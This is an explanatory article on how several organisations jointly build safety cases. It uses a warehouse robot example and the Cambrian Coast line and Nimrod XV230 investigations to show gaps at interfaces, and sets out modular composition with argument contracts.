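# Safety arguments written by several organisations: who endorses, reviews and answers for each part

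## What is a safety argument, and why do several organisations write one together?

A safety argument is the reasoning that links evidence about a system to the claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is the argument together with its evidence, documented so that someone can use it to decide, for example, whether to put a train into service or let a robot work near people. Safety cases are common in the railway and nuclear industries, and by the 1990s the UK Ministry of Defence required them for new equipment. Much of the literature uses the wider term "assurance case", which also covers security, availability and other properties.

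Older methods of assurance relied on rules. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes how engineers investigated accidents and then issued practices to prevent a repeat, so assurance meant showing that a developer had followed those practices. This works well for buildings but less well for novel systems, which can go wrong in ways that nobody has yet recorded. Modern guidelines are more forward-looking but can still leave their reasoning unstated. For example, DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software without explicitly explaining why meeting them is enough. A safety case has to include that explanation, so a reader who is not persuaded can point to the step that fails.

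### A small argument for a warehouse robot

In an invented example, a robot carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. Vendor A supplies its vision system, a camera with a trained model that recognises people. Vendor B supplies a lidar detector, which locates objects by timing reflected laser light. An integrator, the organisation that assembles components into a system, builds the robot around these two parts, and a warehouse operator runs it.

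The argument begins with a claim, a statement that can be true or false and needs support. "The robot is safe" is too vague to qualify. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots that use AI, says that a top claim for such a robot should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk. A better top claim would be: "Release 3 of the robot, carrying pallets at up to 1.5 metres per second in the main aisles of this warehouse, keeps the risk of injury to pedestrians below the agreed limit." Four smaller claims, with illustrative figures, might support it.

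| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vision system misses at most 1 person in 1,000 within 6 metres | Tests on recorded scenes | Lighting of at least 200 lux | Vendor A |
| The lidar detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000 within 6 metres | Trials on a test track | Clean air and a clean lens | Vendor B |
| The robot stops within 2 metres once either sensor reports a person | Braking trials | A dry floor and a load under 500 kg | Integrator |
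| The aisles stay lit, clean and dry, and no load exceeds 500 kg | Inspection and loading records | Staff follow the site rules | Operator |

At least one sensor will almost always detect a person 6 metres ahead, and the robot needs only 2 metres to stop, so it stops well before reaching them. Rushby calls this kind of step inductive because it strongly supports a conclusion without proving it.

The operator has to claim and support whatever the first three parties assume. Rushby points out that a conclusion depends on all its supports being true, so an assumption differs little from any other supporting claim. The practical difference is who has to act on it. When a vendor's claim rests on an assumption that the integrator has to make true, that assumption is a condition of use.

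A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its flight. The defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". The table makes one defeater clear for the warehouse robot, which stops in time unless somebody steps out from between two racks less than 2 metres ahead. In that case, the conclusion would be false even if both sensors worked perfectly.

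People who build a case for a system tend to look for support and overlook doubts, or "defeaters". Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore requires the case to document the search for defeaters and the answers to them. The case also needs to record the reasons for each answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) points out that this matters most when an author dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances have changed.

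Engineers commonly draw such arguments in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows claims as rectangles and evidence as circles, with arrows for the support between them. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), developed by the firm Adelard, uses similar diagrams but places more stress on the written justification for each step. A diagram in either notation can set out a bad argument as neatly as a good one. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), cautions that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. (The group belongs to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network.)

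### What each organisation knows

A large safety case needs several people to work on it simply because of its size. Rushby considers it impractical for one individual to develop and manage a large case, and Kelly, in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, observes that individuals very rarely prepare one. A large firm could split the writing among its own teams, but separate organisations have to take part because each holds knowledge that the others lack.

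Vendor A knows how it designed the vision system, what data it used for training and where the system performed badly in tests. The integrator cannot learn much of this by inspecting the product. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025), which discusses robots that work beside unprotected people, explains that neither traditional code review nor the usual safety assurance practices apply to components built with deep learning. Vendor A may sell the same vision system to a farm and a hospital, and it does not know how quickly this robot brakes or how narrow these aisles are.

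In *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context*, Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied a very similar case, in which vehicles move goods around a factory and must stop before entering a danger zone. They conclude that no single organisation can build the safety case. The supplier of a sensor best understands its properties but can say little about the factory operation as a whole. The integrator has to identify the hazards and judge whether the assembled components control them.

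The positioning system they tested has a reported accuracy of 30 centimetres for 98% of positions, so they placed the vehicle's stop line 30 centimetres short of the danger zone. Other researchers had already found that such systems become less accurate when objects block the line of sight between the tag on a vehicle and the fixed receivers. A supplier can measure accuracy in an open room, but somebody who knows where the racks and machines stand has to judge whether a particular building resembles one.

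In a warehouse, the operator sees the floor on a wet morning and decides whether temporary staff may walk in the aisles. The layout may change the week after the integrator leaves.

The American safety standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, follows nearly the same division. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes a first part for the manufacturer, a second for adapting robots to an application and deploying them in a particular environment, and a third for the user. Under the first part, the manufacturer documents a "specified operating environment" and passes "information for use" to the integrator and eventually to the user (ANSI, 2020). The third part covers managing changes in the "current operating environment" (ANSI, 2026). The current environment can come to differ from the specified one, and the user is the party in a position to notice.

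No single one of these organisations can support the top claim about the warehouse robot. Vendor A lacks the braking trials, the integrator lacks the training data, and the operator usually lacks both. Kelly advises scepticism towards any component vendor that makes a claim about the safety of the whole system. Older industries also divide safety arguments between organisations. Under British regulations of 2000, companies that ran trains, stations and track each submitted their own safety case to the regulator, and Kelly notes that a train company's case would inevitably depend on assumptions about the track.

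### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

An integrator cannot show that a whole system is safe just by collecting a sound claim for every part, because what is true of a part need not be true of the whole. Gohar and colleagues list this mistake, the "fallacy of composition", among the logical errors found in safety cases. For example, having a new battery does not guarantee a successful flight.

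The error can arise even when everybody has told the truth, as with the two sensors on the warehouse robot. Each sensor misses 1 person in 1,000. An integrator who multiplies the two rates expects both to miss the same person once in a million encounters, but the multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent. Suppose that 1% of the people in the aisles wear dark clothing that reflects little light, and that each sensor misses 1 in 20 of them and about 1 in 2,000 of everybody else. Each sensor's overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, because 0.01 × 1/20 and 0.99 × 1/2,000 each come to about 0.0005. But the rate of double misses among people in dark clothing alone is 0.01 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 40,000 encounters, which is 25 times the integrator's figure.

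Both vendors' claims remain true. Neither vendor could have found the problem, since neither has data on the other's misses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence this way, without considering dependence, common causes of failure or mismatched limits of validity.

Parts can also interfere with one another. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) describes components that compete for a shared resource, so that arguments written for each in isolation no longer hold. For example, if the robot's two detectors run on one computer, the vision software may take more processing time in a crowded aisle and delay the lidar result by half a second. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot then travels a further 75 centimetres before it begins to brake, even though nothing has broken. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal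 Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, stress that accidents can come from working components that interact in unsafe ways. Physical additions have similar effects. An arm mounted on a mobile base can alter its sensing, driving, steering and stability, so a specialist quoted in Automation World's *Mobile Robot Safety Standard Published* says that whoever mounts the arm is in effect becoming a manufacturer.

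Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* illustrates the same point with people and departments. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 passengers and crew. The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. Yet a sister ship had once crossed safely with its doors open. The Herald's speed in shallow water and a car deck with no dividers to contain the flooding also contributed to the capsize. The people who decided on ship design, harbour design, cargo and scheduling did not know how their choices affected one another's, and each choice could look correct on its own.

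Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A detector that often stops the robot for shadows is unreliable but may not hurt anybody. A detector that meets its specification exactly can still contribute to an injury if the specification does not suit the aisle where the robot works.

Leveson holds that engineers must control safety at the level of the whole system, and regards methods that begin from component failures as inadequate. Kelly agrees that safety is not a "sum of parts" property but still defends dividing the case, because separate teams can work at the same time and a change to one part need not reopen all the others. He requires at least one part of the case to deal with the interactions. The two positions are compatible if that requirement is met, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever assembles the system. GSN has symbols for a claim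 that somebody else's part of the argument supports, but using them does not replace the analysis of, for example, two sensors on one computer.

### Five acts behind one signature

When several organisations contribute to a case, each usually signs something, and people say that the vendor or the integrator has "signed off". The phrase can refer to any of five acts.

Whoever writes a part of the argument sets out the claims, gathers the evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claims. This person may be a consultant or a junior engineer with no authority to commit the company.

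A reviewer looks for defeaters in the safety argument and reports them. The reviewer can do this well without taking a view on whether the robot should run. An independent assessor is a reviewer from outside the team that wrote the argument.

A party endorses a claim when it states, in its own name, that the claim is true under its stated conditions, and answers for that statement. Vendor A can endorse the claim that its vision system misses at most 1 person in 1,000 when the lighting is at least 200 lux, but it has no basis for endorsing the claim that the robot is safe.

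Accepting a claim means deciding to rely on a claim that another party has endorsed. If the warehouse is lit to 80 lux, vendor A's endorsement is still sound, but an integrator who accepts the claim for that building has made a mistake. Accepting parties also differ in how well they understand the reasoning behind a claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "direct grasp", where decision-makers can reconstruct and defend the reasoning themselves, from "warranted deference", where they cannot, but know what role the reasoning plays and have defensible grounds to trust the people who produced it. The paper treats deference as legitimate provided the decision-maker records why it is warranted. An integrator will often have to defer to vendor A about the inside of a trained model, and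 vendor A's reputation alone would be a weak reason to do so.

Finally, somebody authorises operation and takes responsibility for letting the system run at a given place with the remaining risk. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group assigns the decision to accept a risk to the "duty holder", the accountable person or organisation, and lists internal acceptance, customer acceptance and regulator approval as separate decision points. Authorisation can depend on matters that no review of the evidence would settle. The group cites small airports in remote parts of Scotland, where a system switches on the runway lights remotely so that medical flights can land out of hours. Some failures of that system could cause a crash, but the operation has approval because the flights save several lives a year, more than accidents would probably take.

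Existing guidance does not always keep these acts apart. The working group addresses its guidance to those who "create, review, approve and use" assurance cases, and "approve" could mean vouching for a claim, agreeing to rely on it or letting the system run. One organisation, or one person in a small project, may perform several of these acts, but they are still different because one can be done well while another is done badly. For example, a vendor can endorse a true claim that an integrator wrongly accepts, and an operator can authorise a robot because of a review that nobody meant as an endorsement. Who should write, review, endorse, accept and authorise for the warehouse robot, and for which claims?

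## What has gone wrong where one organisation's argument meets another's?

Dividing a safety case lets each organisation argue about what it knows, but claims can be overlooked where the parts meet. Kelly lists four dangers. The organisations may all fail to examine how the parts interact, as when the warehouse robot's two detectors compete for one computer. Effort may be uneven. If vendor A writes 300 pages about its vision system and the operator supports the claim about lighting with one sentence, the whole argument is no stronger than that sentence. Two parties may do the same work, which Kelly regards as inefficient but not unsafe. Finally, each party may assume that another is handling an objective, so nobody handles it.

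This last danger is hard to spot because every document can look complete. Suppose the lidar detector freezes and keeps sending its last picture of an empty aisle. Vendor B assumes that the integrator's software will detect the stale picture, the integrator assumes that the detector will raise an alarm, and neither writes a claim about the freeze.

Kelly attributes all these dangers to a poor understanding of how the whole case fits together, and recommends planning its structure early in a project. He does not test the list against real failures, but it can be tested against detailed investigations of a railway in Wales and a military aircraft.

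### The Cambrian line in October 2017

On the morning of 20 October 2017, a train on the Cambrian Coast line passed through a 30 km/h (19 mph) speed restriction at about 80 km/h (50 mph). The restriction was there to give people at a level crossing enough warning to cross safely. No accident followed. The main account is *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates railway accidents in the UK to prevent others and does not assign blame.

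The line has no conventional trackside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, and the driver reads them on a screen in the cab. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at a terminal, and a subsystem called GEST passes them to the radio block centre. Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi, supplied the equipment to Network Rail, which owns the track and employs the signallers.

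The radio block centre restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year when its software could not resolve a conflict. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory, and GEST had to send them again. European specifications required the system to manage speed limits to safety integrity level 4, the most demanding of four levels, but Ansaldo had designed GEST to level 2. To compensate, the designers relied on a signaller to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list after each restart, before letting trains run.

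This check could work only if the screen showed what the radio block centre held. But the same GEST software sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the screen. That software had stopped working when the radio block centre restarted shortly after 23:00 on 19 October, so no restrictions went out and the screen continued to show the old ones as if they were in force. The signallers followed their procedure, saw nothing wrong and reopened the line. Three trains ran over it the next morning before the driver of a fourth reported a fault with the cab display.

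RAIB thinks a corrupted database probably stopped the software. It cannot be certain, because the staff who restored the service deleted the database and did not save the logs.

The human check relied on the screen receiving its information by a different route from the one used to upload the restrictions, but RAIB found this in neither the system requirements nor the software requirements. Ansaldo's engineers in France had written the software requirements for colleagues in Spain, who wrote the code and probably did not know that two routes were needed. The hazard log required the screen always to match the radio block centre, but the corresponding test did not cover a failure of the software between them. The need for two routes was missed between two offices of the same company, so boundaries inside a vendor matter too.

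### Who vouched for the French design?

Ansaldo had developed GEST from software for a Spanish high-speed line, and was adapting it for the Paris–Strasbourg high-speed line at the same time as for Wales. The Cambrian safety argument relied on the claims that the French version was safe and that the changes for Wales had not made it less safe. Ansaldo made both claims in a safety report, which Network Rail countersigned. In the report, Ansaldo said that the French product "meets safety requirements", but did not mention that its design was unfinished and might change.

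Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, noticed that the claim about the French version lacked support. It had not seen a report of a full independent assessment of that version, so it raised a "category 1" observation, its most serious class of finding, and asked Ansaldo for the report. Assessors normally base such a report on a generic product safety case, which is a rail safety case for a reusable product. Ansaldo replied that no such case existed because its French client, the state railway SNCF, had not required one.

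Ansaldo instead sent SNCF's review of a safety document about the whole French signalling system. SNCF had raised five issues relevant to GEST and closed them all. Lloyd's Register Rail concluded that this showed an independent assessment with no significant issues outstanding, and closed its observation.

The French signalling system, including its version of GEST, had not yet entered service at that point, and Ansaldo later changed the design. Track maintenance staff, who worked in a different place from the signallers, were to manage the French restrictions and would have had to check them at the signallers' request after every restart. To avoid this, Ansaldo stored the restrictions in memory that survives a restart. The change happened to remove the weakness that later caused the Cambrian failure, but Network Rail and the assessor did not know about the change. Ansaldo could have done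 the same in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the signallers there were checking the screen.

SNCF may have reviewed the document well enough for its own purposes. It was considering a French line and had no reason to ask whether a signaller in Wales could rely on the screen. RAIB later reminded assessors to understand the scope and thoroughness of another body's review before accepting its conclusions.

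The assessor could instead have asked Ansaldo for more evidence or reported the gap to Network Rail's review panel. RAIB thinks the panel might then have demanded further assurance. It also thinks that a rigorous version of the missing generic product safety case, or an equivalent, would probably have exposed the faults in the design.

Hitachi told RAIB that nobody could have prepared a product safety case for GEST, because GEST is based on commercially available hardware and software. Ansaldo had therefore put the safety analysis in the case for the wider control system. RAIB concluded that the existing documents were not an adequate substitute, because they did not identify the safety integrity needed for storing the restrictions and reloading them after a restart. Hitachi's explanation may account for the lack of a separate document, but it does not account for this omission, because Ansaldo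 could have stated the required integrity whatever hardware it used.

Network Rail also had a chance to find the problem. Under European rail standards, a customer should help develop the requirements for a new safety-critical system, and RAIB found that Network Rail's checks in this role were not effective. Network Rail had hired contractors with experience of similar projects and set up several expert review groups. But it did not instruct those groups or the assessor to examine the GEST requirements critically, and it probably lacked the experience to do so itself.

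Another body certified the system against European interoperability rules, which did not require it to examine GEST in any detail. The project had a supplier, a customer, an assessor, a certifier and a foreign railway as reviewer, but none of them had established that the signallers could trust the screen after a restart.

Simon French, then Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said in a statement published with RAIB's findings that digital systems often consist of "black boxes", some bought off the shelf or imported from another application. He said it can be hard to know how each one works or how they will interact once connected.

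### What the regulator recorded afterwards

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates Britain's railways, followed up RAIB's recommendations and reported on them in letters that share the title of RAIB's report. RAIB had asked Hitachi to review its safety processes. Stewart (2020), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, recorded Hitachi's first reply that it had already taken all necessary measures. ORR then asked the company five more questions, including how it recorded the analysis of partly failed systems and used it to prevent errors. Hitachi referred ORR to its previous answer, which listed internal procedures consistent with European standards. ORR accepted this and marked the recommendation as implemented. Hitachi's answers describe a process but give no example of it catching a fault like the one in GEST.

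ORR also asked other railways to respond. HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, had a control system from the same supplier. It asked whether its system would keep speed restrictions through a restart and whether the signallers' screen could be wrong afterwards, then traced both answers through the design rather than relying on the supplier's assurances or its own years of service. HS1's trackside equipment stores the restrictions and sends their status back to the screen. This is a good example of a customer testing a claim before accepting it for its own railway.

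Stewart (2023) closed the recommendation about the customer's role. By then RSSB, the rail industry's standards body, had issued a standard on what customers should do when they buy high-integrity software, and Network Rail's licence requires it to follow that standard or an equivalent. RAIB had specifically wanted customers to have a process for relying on a system that someone had already accepted.

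Since May 2022, the Cambrian equipment has stored its restrictions in memory that survives a restart (Stewart, 2024). Tests showed that the 2017 failure could not recur, and the line's safety no longer depends on a signaller reading a screen. It still depends on one organisation's judgement of how another has worked. Network Rail's own tests formed only a minor part of the claim for the system's integrity, because conventional testing cannot guarantee how software will behave. The claim rests mainly on compliance with software development standards, which a separate body assessed and a Network Rail panel reviewed.

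### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), looking back on an official inquiry into the loss, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. It broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

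The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the aircraft, which should have identified this danger. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

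The Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These percentages overlap because hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the duct that carried hot air through the aircraft, was both open and unclassified.

A supplier that lacks the information to assess a hazard should leave it open and say so, and somebody else can then finish the work. But many of the open entries contained only vague recommendations for "further work", and BAE Systems did not make clear how many hazards it had left open. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave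 concluded that the company had deliberately concealed how much work remained.

The ministry, as customer, and QinetiQ, as adviser, could have discovered this by asking. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, which draws on the Review, describes how the ministry accepted BAE Systems' work with little review or challenge. Haddon-Cave found it unfortunate that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions". He held QinetiQ partly responsible but placed most of the responsibility on others.

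The project team and QinetiQ took BAE Systems' handover to mean that the company had dealt with the hazards, although its own entries showed that it had not. Anyone who saw the ministry's acceptance could reasonably assume that the customer had examined the work and an independent adviser had checked it. In the terms used for the warehouse robot, the parties had treated delivery as endorsement and attendance at a meeting as review.

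The project team had another chance to find the danger in the third phase. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if the team had known at the time what it knew by the inquest, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

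He also criticised the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise in finding old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes the pressure on the ministry from a shift towards financial targets, including a goal of cutting output costs by 20% in five years. A team that reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness in 1998 had already drawn attention to low staffing and declining experience.

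BAE Systems objected to these findings, saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined" (reported in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Even if that is right, the company had left a catastrophic fire hazard without a proper assessment. In a statement carried by WiredGov, the ministry accepted that it had failed in its duty in key areas.

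Other critics object to Haddon-Cave's choice of whom to blame. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* points out that he named organisations and individuals, which an ordinary accident investigation would not do. One web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that Baber should have inherited a safety case that the ministry had maintained continuously, as its own regulations required. Earlier policy meant that no such safety case was being maintained, so Baber did more than his predecessors simply by commissioning one.

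Another, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, complains that Haddon-Cave criticised one officer for savings of 20% over four years but praised another who was in post during three successive cuts of 28% to the airworthiness budget. These critics are defending particular officers, but if their account is right, the failure began earlier, in the early 1990s. The safety case would still be flawed, and the page that defends Baber accepts that his staff and the company may have managed the task poorly.

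### Could clearer endorsements have prevented these failures?

Three of Kelly's dangers appear in both cases.

| Danger | Cambrian line | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interactions | One piece of software controlled both the upload and the screen used to check it | Leaking fuel could reach hot pipes |
| Uneven effort | The European certifier did not have to examine GEST in detail | Nearly four years of work left H73 without a proper assessment |
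| Duplicated work | No clear example | No clear example |
| An objective that nobody handled | A full independent assessment of the French version | Resolving the hazards that BAE Systems left open |

Duplicate reviews may be useful. If two organisations had separately examined the GEST requirements, or read the list of Nimrod hazards, one of them might have noticed the problem. Both projects had several reviewers, which made it easier for each reviewer to believe that another had checked.

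Kelly's list does not include everything that went wrong. The Cambrian argument relied on a review that went out of date when Ansaldo changed the French design. In the Nimrod case, a supplier misled its customer about work it knew was incomplete. Carefully planning a safety case's structure would not necessarily prevent either problem.

Clear endorsements would probably have exposed the gap in the Cambrian argument. Suppose Network Rail had required a named party to endorse the claim "An independent assessor has fully assessed the version of GEST on which ours is based." Ansaldo had no such assessment, SNCF had reviewed a different document for a different purpose, and Lloyd's Register Rail had only read SNCF's comments, so none of them could honestly have signed. Network Rail would then have had to commission an assessment or knowingly accept the risk of going without one. Its countersignature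 on the safety report hid this choice, because it did not show whether Network Rail was vouching for the French product or merely agreeing to rely on what Ansaldo had written.

The same requirement would have helped less with the software fault. A party can endorse only a claim that somebody has written down, and nobody had written that the screen and the upload needed separate routes. RAIB could not establish why the hazard analysis missed this need. To find it, an engineer would have had to know both how GEST worked internally and that the level 4 claim depended on what a signaller saw.

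BAE Systems could have endorsed its assessment of each Nimrod hazard separately and left the endorsement blank where it had no assessment. Hazard H73 would then have reached the project team without an endorsement, and the company could have hidden how much work was unfinished only by signing statements it knew to be false. Separate endorsements would not have improved the assessment of H73, though, and a customer that accepts a safety case with little challenge might overlook the blanks too.

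Both customers also lacked people who could challenge their suppliers. Network Rail was new to the technology, and the Nimrod project team worked in a ministry that was cutting costs and losing experience. If each claim has a named endorser, the customer knows whom to question, but it still needs staff who can understand the answer.

The warehouse robot's integrator could ask vendor B to endorse the claim that its detector raises an alarm within 0.2 seconds of the picture freezing. If vendor B declines, the integrator knows before the robot enters an aisle that it must monitor the detector itself.

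## How can separately written arguments be joined without losing a claim?

Vendor B and the integrator overlooked the frozen lidar picture because neither had to write down what it expected the other to do. An integrator can find such gaps by having every organisation list what its part of the argument supports and what it needs from elsewhere, and comparing the lists. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) sets out a method for this. The method was needed because aircraft makers wanted to run many functions on shared computers and rearrange them later, and a safety case for one fixed arrangement would have needed rewriting after each change.

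Kelly divides the safety case into modules, separable parts of the argument that each have their own claims, evidence and context (the limits and definitions within which the argument holds). Each module's authors must publish an interface with seven items. The table below fills in these items for an invented module, in which the warehouse robot's integrator argues that the robot detects people.

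| Item in the interface | Entry in the integrator's detection module |
|---|---|
| 1. Claims that the module supports | Both sensors miss the same person at most once in 100,000 encounters |
| 2. Evidence in the module | Trials of the two sensors together on the robot |
| 3. Context set in the module | Main aisles only, at up to 1.5 metres per second |
| 4. Claims that still need support from elsewhere | The aisles stay lit to at least 200 lux |
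| 5. Claims supported in a named module | Each sensor misses at most 1 person in 1,000 (vendors A and B) |
| 6. Evidence in a named module | Recordings of people the vision system missed (vendor A) |
| 7. Context set in a named module | The definition of a "person", which includes somebody crouching (vendor A) |

Item 4 lists claims that a module relies on but cannot yet match to a supporting module. For example, the integrator may design the robot before knowing which warehouse will buy it, so it cannot yet name the module that will support the claim about lighting. In vendor B's module, "somebody else detects a frozen picture" would also go under item 4. The list may be incomplete, however, because vendor B will not list a need that it has not noticed.

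### Which claims can outsiders see?

A module may contain hundreds of claims, and its owner can keep some of them private. Other organisations can cite only the public ones. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues write in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that having few public claims makes it easier to work out whom a change affects, but having many makes the module easier to reuse. Only the owner should be able to make a private claim public, so an integrator that needs one has to ask the owner.

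Kelly is stricter about context and evidence, which he says the owner must expose however deep in the argument they occur. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket as a warning about hidden assumptions. Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, explain that its engineers reused some subsystems unchanged for flight 501 and did little extra testing. The engineers had overlooked a change of processing platform and the way a subsystem interacted with the rest of the rocket.

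Vendors also have commercial reasons to hide detail. The current rules for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) allow a module to have several interfaces, so a vendor can show different parties different amounts of detail. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) gives protecting intellectual property as one reason. But the group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) requires even a shortened interface to include all the context for the claims in it. Vendor A could therefore hide how it trained its model, but it would have to disclose that its claim holds only above 200 lux.

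### How do two modules fit together?

Kelly joins modules in three steps. The integrator first looks in each module for claims that need support and match public claims in the other. A match can be partial, with several modules sharing the support for one claim. The integrator then checks that the context and evidence in the two modules are consistent. Finally, it checks that everything one module cites from the other is there.

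Kelly illustrates the citations with a system that performs functions A, B and C. The claim that the system is safe rests on claims that each function is safe. A whole module supports the claim about function A. The claim about function B is supported by one claim in another module (an "away goal" in GSN, which calls claims goals). The claim about function C has no support yet and is marked as unfinished. The argument also needs an away goal stating that all the functions are independent, because functions that are safe on their own may still interfere with one another.

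An away goal repeats a claim from another module word for word, and the author who cites it must leave the supporting argument in that module. Under the GSN standard, the author also asserts that the context of the cited claim is consistent with the context where it is used. Somebody should be ready to defend that assertion.

Checking context is the hardest of the three steps, and Kelly admits that it is much easier to state than to do. Two modules can each look sound when read alone but contradict each other. For example, one team may simplify a calculation by assuming that two parts fail independently, while another team models one part as dependent on the other.

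Fenn and colleagues found that contexts from separately written modules are unlikely ever to match directly. A platform supplier may refer to operating system modes that an application's developers have never heard of. Fenn and colleagues therefore ask whether the supporting claim is good enough wherever the claim it supports has to hold, and whether all the contexts can be true at once. In the warehouse, vendor A might specify at least 200 lux while the operator specifies that half the lamps are off at night. These contexts are compatible only if half the lamps still give at least 200 lux, which somebody has to measure.

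Sometimes the arguments state their claims in different terms. In Kelly's example, a supplier has followed civil aviation guidance for its software, but the system that uses the software must meet a military standard with a different scale of integrity levels. The integrator cannot simply declare the two levels equivalent, so Kelly adds a module between the two arguments. Its author breaks both levels down into specific requirements, such as those on testing, and argues from one set to the other.

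### Why did the avionics companies abandon tables?

When two modules fit together, Kelly wants the join recorded in an argument contract. This contract, which is separate from any commercial contract, states which claim in one module supports which claim in another and on what conditions. He proposed a table listing the modules involved, the matched claims, the context and evidence that the parties agree are consistent, and the citations they have checked.

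In 2006 the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies including BAE Systems and General Dynamics, tried this on an aircraft system. The UK Ministry of Defence paid the group to develop a modular safety argument for the system. Fenn and colleagues, writing for the group with Kelly as a co-author, report that the tables were difficult to use. It was unclear what a table should cover, and the engineers struggled to fit the necessary information into it. The tables were also separate from the GSN diagrams, so a reader could not see where the arguments were joined.

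The most serious problem was that the table could record that claim X supported claim Y but not why. For example, suppose the warehouse operator claims that staff replace failed lamps within a day, and vendor A needs at least 200 lux. The table could list these as a match, even though working lamps can be too dim. To connect the two claims, the argument must also state how much light the lamps give when new, how much they lose with age, and how dark an aisle becomes while a lamp is out.

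The group therefore made each contract a small argument of its own. The claim that needs support goes at the top and the claims that support it go at the bottom. The author sets out the reasoning between them, with the relevant context from both sides and a justification for the match. The module that needs support refers only to the contract, not to the supplier's module. If the integrator changes supplier, it can rewrite the contract without changing the module that needs support.

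This is the companies' own account of one project, and they were still trying out the new form when they published it. They did not count how many errors each form let through. The 2021 standard still permits a table but recommends their contract module for more complex relationships. That seems sensible, because a table loses little when two claims have the same wording and context.

### What happens in the third partition?

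In the group's worked example, several applications run on one aircraft computer. The applications' module needs the claim that the computer's architecture prevents "undesired communications" between applications, meaning any exchange except through predefined mechanisms. Whoever writes that module does not need to know how the architecture does this. The architecture's module provides a claim about partitioning, which keeps programs in separate compartments of the computer.

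A piece of context lower down in the architecture's module limits the supporting argument to two partitions, p and q. The two claims appear to fit because somebody who reads only the supporting claim would think that it covered every partition. Fenn and colleagues therefore require whoever writes a contract to collect context from below the supporting claim as well as from above it.

To extend the example, suppose that navigation software runs in partition p, engine monitoring runs in q, and the contract holds. An engineer then adds a maintenance log in a third partition, r. There are now three pairs of applications, but the architecture's argument covers only one of them.

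| Pair of applications | Partitions | Does the architecture's argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation and engine monitoring | p and q | Yes |
| Navigation and maintenance log | p and r | No |
| Engine monitoring and maintenance log | q and r | No |

Partition r may work perfectly, but nobody has shown that it does. The claim about undesired communications is no longer supported, even though every statement in the architecture's module is still true. A contract table that recorded only the matched claims would have the same entry before and after the change, but in the contract argument a reviewer would see "p and q only" beneath a claim about all the applications.

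The integrator could ask the platform's supplier to extend its argument to r, or it could leave the log out. It could also move the log into p or q, but the partition would then not separate the log from the application already there.

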